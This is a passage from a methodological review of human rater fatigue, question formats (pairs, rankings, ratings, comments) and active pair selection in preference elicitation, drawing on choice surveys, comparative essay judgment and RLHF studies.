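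Other researchers have found learning followed by fatigue. In the studies Hess and colleagues review, Hu found that the scale rose over the first six questions and then fell, while Caussade and colleagues put the turning point at nine. Raffaelli and colleagues found that learning dominated the first ten of sixteen questions. Brazell and Louviere asked 96 questions and also found a rise followed by a fall. In a sixteen-question survey by Bateman and colleagues, however, the least reliable answers came in the middle and the last answer was the most reliable. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, describe the evidence as mixed.

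Researchers can also look for fatigue by giving some people a longer survey than others. In *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011) gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 choices about dental services. Answers were somewhat more variable with 17 choices than with 5. Response rates did not differ, and people with longer surveys were not systematically less certain of their answers. Bech and colleagues conclude that people can manage 17 choices "without problems". But this comparison can understate a late decline because it pools the last few answers in the long survey with all the earlier ones.

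Averages can also hide differences between people. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland to make 16 choices about schemes to save rare fish. When they assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, the scale was about 12% lower in the last four questions than in the four before. When they let the model sort people into groups with different patterns, about two-thirds gave stable answers throughout, and most of the others changed both early and late in the survey. The exact shares are uncertain because the groups are statistical estimates, and because they chose the boundaries between early, middle and late questions partly for the best fit to the data.

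For one small part of the sample, within the unstable groups, price counted about sixty times as heavily in the last four questions as in the middle four, and saving more species no longer counted in a scheme's favour. These people seem to have used a shortcut, such as always taking the cheaper scheme. Fatigue could explain this, but most of them had also relied heavily on price in the first eight questions. Either way, an analyst looking only for noisier answers could miss the change, because someone who always picks the cheaper option answers very consistently.

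### Where the limit of 15 to 20 comes from

Survey planners often treat 15 to 20 questions as the most that one person can answer well, a limit that matches usual research practice. Hess and colleagues write that surveys with up to 20 questions are not uncommon in some fields, and *Polarization of Tastes* (Gajderowicz and Grotkowska, 2019) gives 10 to 25 as the standard range for studies of stable preferences.

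The limit of 15 to 20 comparisons is roughly the most that the surveys above tested, and none of them shows that answers start to worsen in that range. Bradley and Daly saw a decline well before 15 and recommended about ten. Hess and colleagues found no general decline, but their longest surveys had 16 questions, so they could not have found a limit of 20. Bech and colleagues saw slightly noisier answers at 17 comparisons and considered that number acceptable.

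Researchers who have asked for more comparisons have found that people cope fairly well. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* describes online experiments in which people completed up to 30 choices between profiles with several attributes. Satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without thinking it through, increased over the 30 tasks, but only to a limited extent.

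Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied both the number of questions and the number of options in each, and found that six questions with five options worked best. Someone who answers six such questions has read 30 descriptions, as many as in 15 pairwise comparisons, so their result does not support a limit of six pairs.

*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* (Tully, Bernsten and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey that asked only six questions because people in a pilot had tired of twelve. Each question presented two schemes for sharing personal data, each described by five statements about matters such as who would use the data and who would keep any profit. The British rail survey asked more than twice as many questions, but each one required only a trade-off between two of three features, such as time and cost. A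 planner can better judge what raters can manage from a pilot with the actual material than from a general rule.

### Forty comparisons, and several hundred

Assessment by pairwise comparison begins about where the survey evidence ends, given the median of 42 comparisons per rater in Kinnear and colleagues' datasets.

Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, asked 13 people to compare 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller. This took an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds, or about 19 seconds per pair, including replays and a confidence rating. Participants then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, giving an average of 3.7 out of 20. Effort was the highest of the six components, at 7.7.

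Straight after the 40 comparisons, each participant judged four more pairs as a check on the program that had learned their preferences. The program had predicted that the vibrations in every check pair would be far apart, and it correctly predicted 92% of the choices. People were therefore still answering sensibly after 40 comparisons, at least when the vibrations were far apart.

This does not show that the fortieth answer was as good as the first. Zhang and colleagues assumed that preferences stayed constant during the session and did not model fatigue. The program also chose each pair based on earlier answers, so a simple comparison of early and late answers could not separate fatigue from changes in difficulty. The low workload scores are encouraging, but in Simon and colleagues' experiment with pairs of tones, how tired people felt was almost unrelated to how much their judgment had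 worsened.

Gajderowicz and Grotkowska ran a much longer study, with 144 questions per person. They recruited 801 students and recent graduates in Warsaw to rank four job offers in each question. The questions came in nine sessions of 16, and the fieldwork lasted nearly three months. Participants spent about 2,050 hours on 102,752 questions, or an average of 72 seconds per question and 19 minutes per session. Of those who started, 643 finished all nine sessions.

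Participants' preferences diverged as the study went on, but each person's preferences varied less from question to question than preferences did across the sample. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska argue that people may have been working out what they wanted. In the position-by-position test, diverging tastes make the average scores worse at predicting individual choices, so the estimated scale can fall even if everyone is answering as carefully as before. To avoid mistaking this for less careful answering, a planner needs enough answers from each person to estimate individual preferences, or at least a model that allows tastes to differ and change.

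### When agreement falls over weeks

Over weeks of work, the quality of ratings can fall for reasons that have little to do with the number of questions in a session. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students sorted single tweets into categories such as positive, negative and neutral rather than comparing pairs, but the records are unusually detailed.

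After a training round, the students labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The largest drop was from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

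The longer runs are weaker evidence of lost attention than they seem. Two categories cover most of the tweets, so the average run would be about 1.6 labels long even if the dataset's final labels came in random order. A somewhat larger share of neutral or negative tweets in the later batches could therefore lengthen the runs even if raters stayed equally attentive.

Faster work did not explain the fall in agreement either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. They also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

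The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute, 0.80 when it took them between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when it took longer. The time gaps grew in later batches, which coincided with university deadlines and exam preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time share similar energy levels and interpretations. But standards are unlikely to drift much within an hour, so the very high agreement within a minute needs another explanation. The students might sometimes have sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

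At the recorded pace, the whole job would have taken each student between 9 and 20 hours, spread over ten weeks. That is not an extreme workload, and the study cannot separate the effect of the tweets already labelled from the effect of other things in the students' lives. It does show that agreement can fall a long way during a project even when the average over the whole dataset, here 0.76, still looks excellent.

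Evidence from a much larger group of workers points the other way. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Quality was very stable among people who repeated the same task for weeks or months, and a worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their long-run quality. When the researchers varied the quality they required, workers did not adjust to the threshold. Those above it carried on as usual, and those below it tended to leave.

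### The dispute over decision fatigue

A broader theory, called decision fatigue, holds that making decisions is tiring and makes later decisions worse. Its best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

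Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon pointed out that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. As with the easy opening pair in the Dutch train survey, a difference between early and late cases can look like a change in the people who judge them.

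A more recent field study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no sign of the decline the theory predicts. It applied an analysis fixed in advance to a large set of real decisions by healthcare staff. These staff have strong reasons to stay attentive, so the result may not carry over to someone comparing chatbot answers for a small fee. But planners have no good reason to assume that every decision uses up some of a rater's capacity for the next one.

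### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when workload is measured in minutes, because limits expressed as a number of questions mean little unless the questions are similar. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips, so forty comparisons would take them less than four minutes. Forty comparisons of vibrations would take 13 minutes, and forty at the pace of the job survey would take 48. In one robotics experiment, raters completed about 41 in half an hour.

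Time cannot be the whole explanation, because Hess and colleagues' longest surveys had more options and more attributes per question than Bradley and Daly's and still showed no general decline. Hess and colleagues found no obvious link between their results and how the surveys were designed, how they were administered or who took part.

How people take part may still sometimes matter. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, compared people who answered questions about high-speed internet service by post with people who answered online. The postal answers were consistent throughout, while the online answers got worse. People can put a paper questionnaire down and come back to it, which might have helped them stay consistent. The two groups may also have differed in how much they cared about the survey.

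Dropout can make a group look steadier than its members are. Suppose 80 of 100 raters get 80% of pairs right and the other 20 get 60% right, for an average of 76%. If the weaker 20 quit halfway and everyone else slips to 76%, the average stays at 76% even though every remaining rater has become less accurate. A stable average is reassuring only if it covers the same people from start to finish. In the job survey, one in five participants left before the end.

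Practice can hide fatigue in a similar way, and very short surveys can look worse because raters get so little of it. The first few answers may be among the poorest, as they were in the Danish survey, where many people chose the option on the left. Some of the studies suggest that learning continues for six to ten questions, so someone who answers only five may stop while their judgments are still improving. In that case, splitting a large number of comparisons among as many raters as possible reduces fatigue, but more of the answers come from beginners.

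For short, simple choices, planners can reasonably ask about 15 questions without expecting a general decline in answer quality, and 30 or 40 can be workable. The evidence gives no comparable figure for pairs of long documents, or for raters who judge hundreds of pairs. Zhao and colleagues' painting experts spent about 42 seconds on each comparison, so a block of 16 took them 11 minutes and all 612 took more than seven hours. The choice surveys provide some evidence about fatigue during the first block, but very little about fatigue after several hours of rating.

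## Choosing the form of the question by the effort it demands

Some comparisons take much more effort than others, so a planner can reduce raters' work by changing the questions as well as by asking fewer of them. Instead of comparing two candidates, raters can score one at a time, rank several, pick the best and worst of a set, or say in their own words what they would change.

### What makes a comparison hard

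*The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (Van Daal et al., 2017) uses a framework in which a task becomes more complex as the amount, diversity or uncertainty of the information increases. Longer answers increase the amount. Reading two 600-word answers takes five minutes at 240 words a minute. The rater must also work out which passages correspond and move back and forth between them, as *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) describes.

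Diversity increases when the candidates differ in kind or when several criteria apply. A rater can check two summaries of the same article against each other because they make mostly the same points, but a personal story and a statistical argument may have no points in common. Each extra criterion requires another judgment about both candidates and sometimes a trade-off, such as the one between safety and clarity in the rice example. One examiner in Walland's study found comparing essays tiring because it meant "holding many different aspects of two responses in your head at once".

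Uncertainty is greatest when two candidates are close in quality. To see how this affects raters, van Daal and colleagues had 49 people, most of them working in education or training to teach, compare pupils' argumentative essays on two topics. Another 13 raters, all art or art history teachers, compared work from pupils' visual arts portfolios. After each pair, raters scored its difficulty from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with the final ranking, and about four in five choices did.

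When raters chose accurately, they found pairs easier the further apart the two candidates were in the ranking. Each extra standard deviation of distance lowered the reported difficulty by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. At an average distance, inaccurate choices felt 0.40 to 0.63 standard deviations harder than accurate ones, and they felt hard whether the candidates were close or far apart. Raters therefore seem to have some sense of when they are choosing inaccurately, even on pairs that should be easy.

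Distance and accuracy together explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in difficulty. Some raters found the work harder than others did, and the study did not measure the effect of length or of differences in kind. A planner can often reduce effort by shortening the candidates or dropping a criterion. Avoiding close pairs is a worse way to reduce it, because those pairs are the most informative.

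### Measuring the effort

Time is the easiest measure of effort, since software can record it without asking the rater anything. But time alone doesn't distinguish a guess from an efficient decision, or a break from careful thought. Quick decisions aren't always careless. One of Walland's examiners often decided after a paragraph or two, worried about going too fast, and went back over some pairs more slowly, but reached the same verdicts.

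The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they performed, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare all 15 pairs of scales to show which mattered most to their workload. Unlike timing the task, the questionnaire can separate physical strain from mental strain.

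People usually fill in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, after a whole block of work, so it doesn't show which questions were hard. Half an hour of easy pairs may also get a higher workload score than five minutes of difficult ones. The questionnaire measures how the work felt, not how accurate the answers were.

Employees may also praise a tool they don't find useful. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six in-house raters a tool for highlighting words. All six said it was useful, but one never highlighted anything. The researchers suspect that raters may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. How often raters changed their top choice before submitting was more informative, because it was related to how much they agreed with each other. Software can record these changes as easily as it records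 time.

### Ranking several candidates at once

A ranking of $k$ candidates implies an answer for each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs among them, which is 6 pairs for four candidates and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues used this to get more training data from each rater when they developed OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev explain in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) that raters judged $k$ answers to the same prompt, and each set became $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons for the reward model.

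The pairwise comparisons implied by a ranking give less information than the same number of separate judgments. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, the ranking puts A above C, whatever the rater would have said about A and C alone. Four candidates form six pairs, and six separate answers could come out in 64 ways, but the candidates have only 24 possible orders. A ranking of four therefore contains at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits of information instead of 6. A ranking of nine contains at most 18.5 bits instead of 36.

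Errors in the pairs are also correlated. A rater who misreads one of nine answers may rank it in the wrong place and get as many as eight pairs wrong. If a different rater had judged each pair, one person's misreading would have affected only one pair. An analyst who treats the 36 pairs as independent will therefore report standard errors that are too small.

The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, avoids some of this double counting. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of four candidates, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With the scale set to 1, the probability of ranking the candidates A, B, C, D is:

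$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}\times\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}\times\frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

If the four candidates are equally good, this correctly gives 1/24, whereas multiplying the probabilities of six independent pairs gives 1/64. The model can't correct a misreading or one person's unusual taste, so each candidate still needs several raters.

Raters can also pick only the best and the worst of a set of $k$ candidates. The best beats the other $k-1$ candidates, and the worst also loses to the $k-2$ candidates in between, so the two choices give the order of $2k-3$ pairs. With four candidates, only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

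| What one answer implies | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only, $k-1$ pairs | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Best and worst, $2k-3$ pairs | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Full ranking, $k(k-1)/2$ pairs | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| Most information in a full ranking | 4.6 bits | 6.9 bits | 18.5 bits |

For sets of four or five candidates, picking the best and worst determines the order of most pairs and spares the rater from ranking the middle candidates, which are often the closest together. With nine candidates, it leaves the order of more than half the pairs unknown.

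### What a ranking costs

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, count comparing a pair as one unit of effort and ranking $k$ candidates as $k$ units. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure this effort.

Whether $k$ is a reasonable estimate of the effort of ranking $k$ candidates depends on how raters spend their time. If they spend nearly all of it reading, a ranking should take about as much effort as $k/2$ pairs, because each pair means reading two candidates. If they spend nearly all of it deciding, the effort is closer to the number of comparisons needed to sort the set, which in the worst case is 5 for four candidates and 19 for nine. An estimate of $k$ falls between these extremes, and probably overstates the effort of ranking a few long documents, provided that raters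 can remember them all.

Chen and colleagues checked their count by timing 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were choosing AI-generated portraits for magazine covers. Comparing a pair took 2.8 seconds on average and a full ranking took 11.5, about four times as long. If the workers ranked five images, as in the example in their instructions, the rule predicts 14 seconds, which is roughly right. The rule was wrong for ranking only the top three images, which took 16.7 seconds, about six times as long as a pair, perhaps because workers first had to decide which three to rank. Picking the best and worst also involves choosing from a set, so it may not be faster than a full ranking.

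The times for full rankings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds. The images also came with scores for the two qualities that mattered, realism and vividness, so workers could rank them partly by reading numbers, which people ranking essays can't do.

The workers themselves, however, rated full ranking as the least mentally demanding, at 2.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 for pairs and 3.00 for ranking the top three. They may have found one longer task less tedious than many short ones, but with only 21 people, the difference between full ranking and pairs could easily be due to chance.

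Chen and colleagues then used the measured times in a simulation that allowed the same total effort for each form of question. On an engineering design problem, the best option found through full rankings had 92% of the best possible value, compared with 97% for pairs. On a radiotherapy planning problem, the figures were 80% for rankings and 77% for pairs, with large margins of error. The extra pairs in a ranking therefore gave no clear advantage once the simulation accounted for the extra time.

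### Examiners who tried both

Walland's fifteen examiners used both forms on real exam essays. Besides judging the 100 pairs, each examiner ranked eight packs of ten essays from a separate set of 150 with the same spread of marks. The order of the two tasks varied, and afterwards the examiners filled in questionnaires and gave half-hour interviews.

In theory, ranking is much more efficient. Ranking eight packs of ten essays yields 360 implied pairs and takes 80 readings if the examiner reads each essay once per pack, while judging 100 pairs directly can take up to 200 readings. But most examiners who had a preference favoured pairs, by seven to three on mental demand and seven to one on ease of use. The rest felt much the same about both methods.

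Several examiners found ten essays too many to keep in mind. One noticed the differences at first but began to lose track around the seventh essay. Some had to reread essays several times, which uses up the time that ranking is supposed to save, and the software was awkward with packs of that size. Some examiners read everything before ranking, while others placed each essay as they went. Others gave each essay a mark and sorted the marks, which turns the ranking into a set of ratings.

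Comparing essays in pairs also caused problems. Some examiners felt they were judging too quickly and might miss details or rely too heavily on the opening paragraphs. Others didn't find the task quick. Near the end, one examiner found it a treat to read an essay that had not already appeared in another pair.

Walland reports what the examiners thought, not how long they took or how accurate they were, so the study doesn't show which form gives better results for the same effort. The examiners' views do suggest that packs of ten are a poor choice for essays. Earlier research by Black suggested packs of three, which Walland considers worth investigating. A pack of three gives three pairs from three readings, whereas judging the pairs separately would take six, and three essays are much easier to remember than ten.

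### Rating one candidate at a time

A rating requires looking at only one candidate, so it should take less time than a comparison. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 20 people who were training simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip, using clips that lasted one to two seconds. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order, with a ten-minute break between the two tasks.

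Participants made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They found comparing more demanding and more frustrating, although they liked the two methods equally. For the running robot, where the two clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

Participants took longer to answer when comparing, but each comparison covers two clips, so they got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. A good-or-bad rating and a comparison can each carry at most one bit, so ratings could still yield more information per minute because participants answered them faster. For the same amount of human time, the running and swimming robots trained on ratings did as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

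It isn't clear how far this applies to harder material. With only two grades, there was less room for scores to drift. The method also can't distinguish between two clips that are both good. When one of the researchers tried two to eight grades, three to seven worked best, but these were only one person's ratings.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two people judged each pair, and each did so twice, once by scoring both answers from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. Agreement was similar, at 0.38 for preferences worked out from the scores and 0.40 for direct choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

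This contrasts with the studies of paintings and gestures, where comparisons gave more consistent results than scores. The students judged only 40 pairs each, which may have left little time for their standards to drift. But the painting experts scored only 50 paintings on the same five-point scale, so the small number of judgments can't be the whole explanation.

The form of the question also affected which items people disagreed about. Few of the items that caused serious disagreement in one form did so in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same person's preferences matched exactly across the two forms 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the forms measure somewhat different things. But people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, and the study did not repeat either form to measure how often.

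### Asking for a comment instead

The experiment in which raters managed about 41 comparisons in half an hour comes from *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026). The raters were ten adults, aged 45 on average, whose partial or complete paralysis limited the use of their arms. Each watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. The aim was to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how close it should come.

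Participants gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order. A questionnaire asking them to choose settings for seven situations took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. Commenting freely by speech or text while watching the task in stages took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Comparing every pair of configurations required 153 comparisons, so the researchers stopped that part after 30 minutes. By then participants had completed 41 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. At that pace, about 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

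Participants rated the workload of comments lower than that of comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale. Comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants still rated them better on mental demand, physical demand and how well they felt they had done. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire because one participant came to the comments exhausted from the comparisons. Without that participant, comments scored better on those scales too.

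The difference in scores between comparing and commenting partly reflects the study's design. Participants rated half an hour of comparing and about six minutes of commenting, so the scores don't show that a single comparison is more tiring than a single comment. Shankar and colleagues also set out to ask about every pair. Asking about only some of them could have taken much less time, although the researchers argue that even this would be too much for people with severe impairments.

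The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a language model had to turn them into rules. It sorted each person's remarks using a framework from occupational therapy, inferred a default and any exceptions for each setting, and wrote these as decision trees. For example, if someone disliked the robot coming up on their left, a tree could set a greater distance on that side. A second model checked the trees for structural errors.

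Two experts checked the translation and found all 42 inferred preferences in the finished trees. Participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. Three occupational therapists judged that the settings reflected what people had asked for and posed no physical or practical risks. But the robot never ran with the new settings, and nobody compared them with settings learned from the questionnaire or the pairs. The study therefore shows that comments can produce acceptable settings with much less effort, but not that they capture preferences more accurately.

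A comment is efficient because it can include the reason. A rater who says that the robot is too fast identifies in a few words which setting to change and in which direction. If the rater only prefers video A to video B, the program has to infer the reason.

Adjusting a target directly has the same advantage. Chen and colleagues also let people set minimum and preferred levels with sliders. The Mechanical Turk workers rated this form the most demanding, at 3.75 out of 5 for mental effort, but also the best at expressing what they wanted. One expert then used it to plan radiotherapy for three past cancer patients, with 30 minutes per case. The plans scored 1.11 on average, where 1 matches the plan doctors had approved, compared with 0.80 for plans reached through pairwise comparisons. The slider system also had its own way of choosing which plans to show, so the sliders alone don't explain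 the difference. Still, a harder question can save work overall if each answer provides more information.

### Making candidates quicker to compare

When raters compare long texts, a planner can keep the pairwise format and change how the texts appear on screen. Gooding and colleagues tried this with summaries of web articles. Their six trained raters had been picking the best of five summaries for at least six months. In the new interface, clicking a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, so that raters could find the overlap more quickly.

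The raters took longer with the new interface, and their average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the task had also changed from picking one summary to choosing how many of the top ones to rank and putting them in order. The raters were also used to the old interface, and agreement had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 items. The study can't show whether highlighting helps, but its results are a good reason not to change the interface and the question at the same time.

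Shi and colleagues kept the question the same. Their interface, DxHF, splits each of two answers into short claims, fades those that matter less to the user's question, and draws links between similar claims. With the rice question, a rater might see the claim that reheating makes the rice safe linked to the claim that it does not, without having to find the first claim in the third paragraph of a long answer.

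In an online experiment with 160 people, DxHF raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer. It also added 18 seconds to each comparison. Accuracy means agreement with the choices recorded in a public dataset, so these gains depend on how good those choices were.

Whether the interface saves time overall depends on how long an ordinary comparison takes. If raters are right 65% of the time and the interface raises that by 4.7 percentage points, the number of judgments needed to separate two candidates falls from 117 to 68 by Lee's rule of thumb. The interface then saves time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 25 seconds, as comparisons of long answers usually do.

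Splitting a text into claims removes much of what makes it pleasant or tedious to read. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Raters also depend on the software to split the text correctly and to fade the right claims.

Other designers have tried to cover more candidates with each answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a robot's behaviours in a branching circular chart, where the user can select single behaviours or whole groups to compare. If the user prefers every behaviour in a group of five to every behaviour in a group of four, one answer covers 20 pairs. The method is safest when the behaviours within each group are very similar, because a preference between groups may not hold for every pair.

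### Matching the form to the job

Pairs are a sensible default for essays and long answers, because raters need to keep only two texts in mind. A display that splits the texts into claims may be worth the extra seconds when the choice depends mostly on facts, but raters should see the whole text when it depends on style. Packs of three are worth piloting, but the examiners' difficulties are a strong argument against packs of ten.

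Asking raters to rank four or five candidates at a time is reasonable when they can take in each one at a glance, as with images or short clips, as long as the analyst doesn't treat the resulting pairs as independent. If the goal is to find a single winner, raters can pick the best of each small set without ranking the rest.

Ratings are most useful when a candidate has to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. Someone comparing two dreadful clips can say which is better, but not that both are dreadful. White and colleagues suggest using quick ratings to guide the early stages of training and then comparisons to refine the result. Raters could handle a large set of designs the same way, first rating each one good or bad and then comparing only the good ones.

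Comments and sliders suit one person adjusting something with a few known settings, such as a robot's speed or a radiation dose. They are less useful for ranking 150 essays, because an exam board needs answers it can combine across examiners, and a comment such as "livelier opening, weaker ending" doesn't show which essay should get the higher grade.

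## Choosing which pairs to put to people

The choice of which candidates to show together affects how much each answer adds to the scores and how hard the rater has to work to give it. The most statistically useful pairs are often the ones raters find hardest.

### Random and balanced pairing

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. If 100 essays share 1,000 comparisons, each essay appears 20 times on average, but about one in a hundred will appear ten times or fewer. Balanced pairing evens out the counts. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Initial Essay Quality Scores to Increase the Efficiency of Comparative Judgment*, describe the usual approach, in which software picks an essay with fewer comparisons than the rest and pairs it with another at random.

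The comparisons also have to link all the candidates. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of candidates, nobody can tell how one group's scores relate to the other's. The simulations in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* avoided this by comparing the first candidate with the second, the second with the third, and so on, then the last with the first, before drawing any random pairs.

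A planner can prepare a random or balanced list before anyone starts work. With active selection, software has to process each answer, or each round of answers, before choosing the next pairs. Alastair Pollitt proposed a well-known rule for essays in 2012, which pairs those with the closest estimated scores. Swiss tournaments, which come from chess, work in rounds and match candidates with similar results so far.

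### One active choice, step by step

More elaborate methods start with a probability distribution over the candidates' scores. For every possible pair, the software calculates how much an answer should narrow that distribution. It asks about the pair whose answer should narrow it most, updates the distribution with the answer and repeats.

Suppose there are three chatbot answers, A, B and C. Raters have already compared A and B many times, and the two are only 0.4 units apart, but it is unclear which is ahead. C is new and might be much better or much worse than both. The table lists four equally likely possibilities and the chance of each comparison result under each one.

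| Scores of A, B and C | Probability before | A beats B | C beats A | C beats B | Probability after C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, −0.2, 1.4 | 25% | 60% | 77% | 83% | 38% |
| −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | 25% | 40% | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 | 25% | 60% | 17% | 23% | 8% |
| −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 25% | 40% | 23% | 17% | 12% |

Averaged over the four rows, every pair has a 50% chance of going either way. But the pairs are not equally informative. The expected information from one answer, in bits, is:

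$$I = H(\bar p) - \sum_k w_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability of row $k$, $p_k$ is the chance of a given result in that row, and $\bar p$ is the average chance over all the rows. The first term measures the uncertainty in the rater's answer, and the second measures how much of that uncertainty would remain if the scores were known.

The calculation gives $1 - 0.97 = 0.03$ bits for A against B. The outcome is uncertain mainly because the two answers are so similar that any rater would struggle to separate them. The calculation gives $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits for C against either of the others, because a rater could probably tell which is better but the software can't yet predict which one they would choose. The software should therefore show raters a pair that includes C.

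Suppose it shows C and A, and the rater prefers C. To update, the software multiplies each row's probability by the chance of that answer in that row, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. For the first row, the product is $0.25 \times 0.77 = 0.19$, and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives 38%. C now has an 80% chance of being the best of the three. B now has a 53% chance of being better than A, because losing to C counts slightly against A. The most informative question is now C against B, at 0.189 bits, just ahead of repeating C against A, at 0.185.

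These figures depend on the rater's scale. If fatigue has halved it, the first question yields 0.08 bits instead of 0.28, and the answer should raise C's chance of being best to 67%. Software that still uses the original scale will calculate 80%, and will use that overestimate to choose the next questions and decide when to stop.

### Informative pairs and easy pairs

Many active methods look for pairs whose outcome is close to even. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are informative because they are the most ambiguous. Statistical theory supports this once the scores are roughly known. The information in an answer is then approximately proportional to $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two scores, where $p$ is the probability that the first item is preferred. $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair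 that goes the same way 90% of the time. If two differences are equally uncertain, the closer pair therefore provides more information.

The rule fails when it ignores the variance, as the example of A and B shows. It also treats every question as taking the same time and effort. Raters in van Daal and colleagues' study found close pairs harder, and a hard pair may well take longer. If a close pair gives 0.20 bits in a minute and a clearer one gives 0.15 bits in half a minute, the clearer pair gives 50% more information per minute. Its advantage is larger if hard pairs also make later answers worse.

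*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that an active method can go badly wrong when it ignores the rater. In one example, a household robot is learning how fast to move, and its user's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A method that tries to split the range in half will ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. Volume removal, a popular method, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences. The paper proves that the method's formula gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

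They solve this with the information formula above, which subtracts the rater's own uncertainty. A question then scores well if the software can't predict the answer but the rater can give it confidently. A question with two identical options scores zero.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with people. Fifteen watched simulations of a car and a robot that tosses objects, and 12 watched a real robot arm. For each task, each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-based questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and when shown the behaviour each method had learned, they preferred the one from the information-based questions.

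The user study found that information gain worked better than volume removal, but it didn't test random questions. In simulations, modelled raters made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions. Adding an "about equal" button reduced mistakes further.

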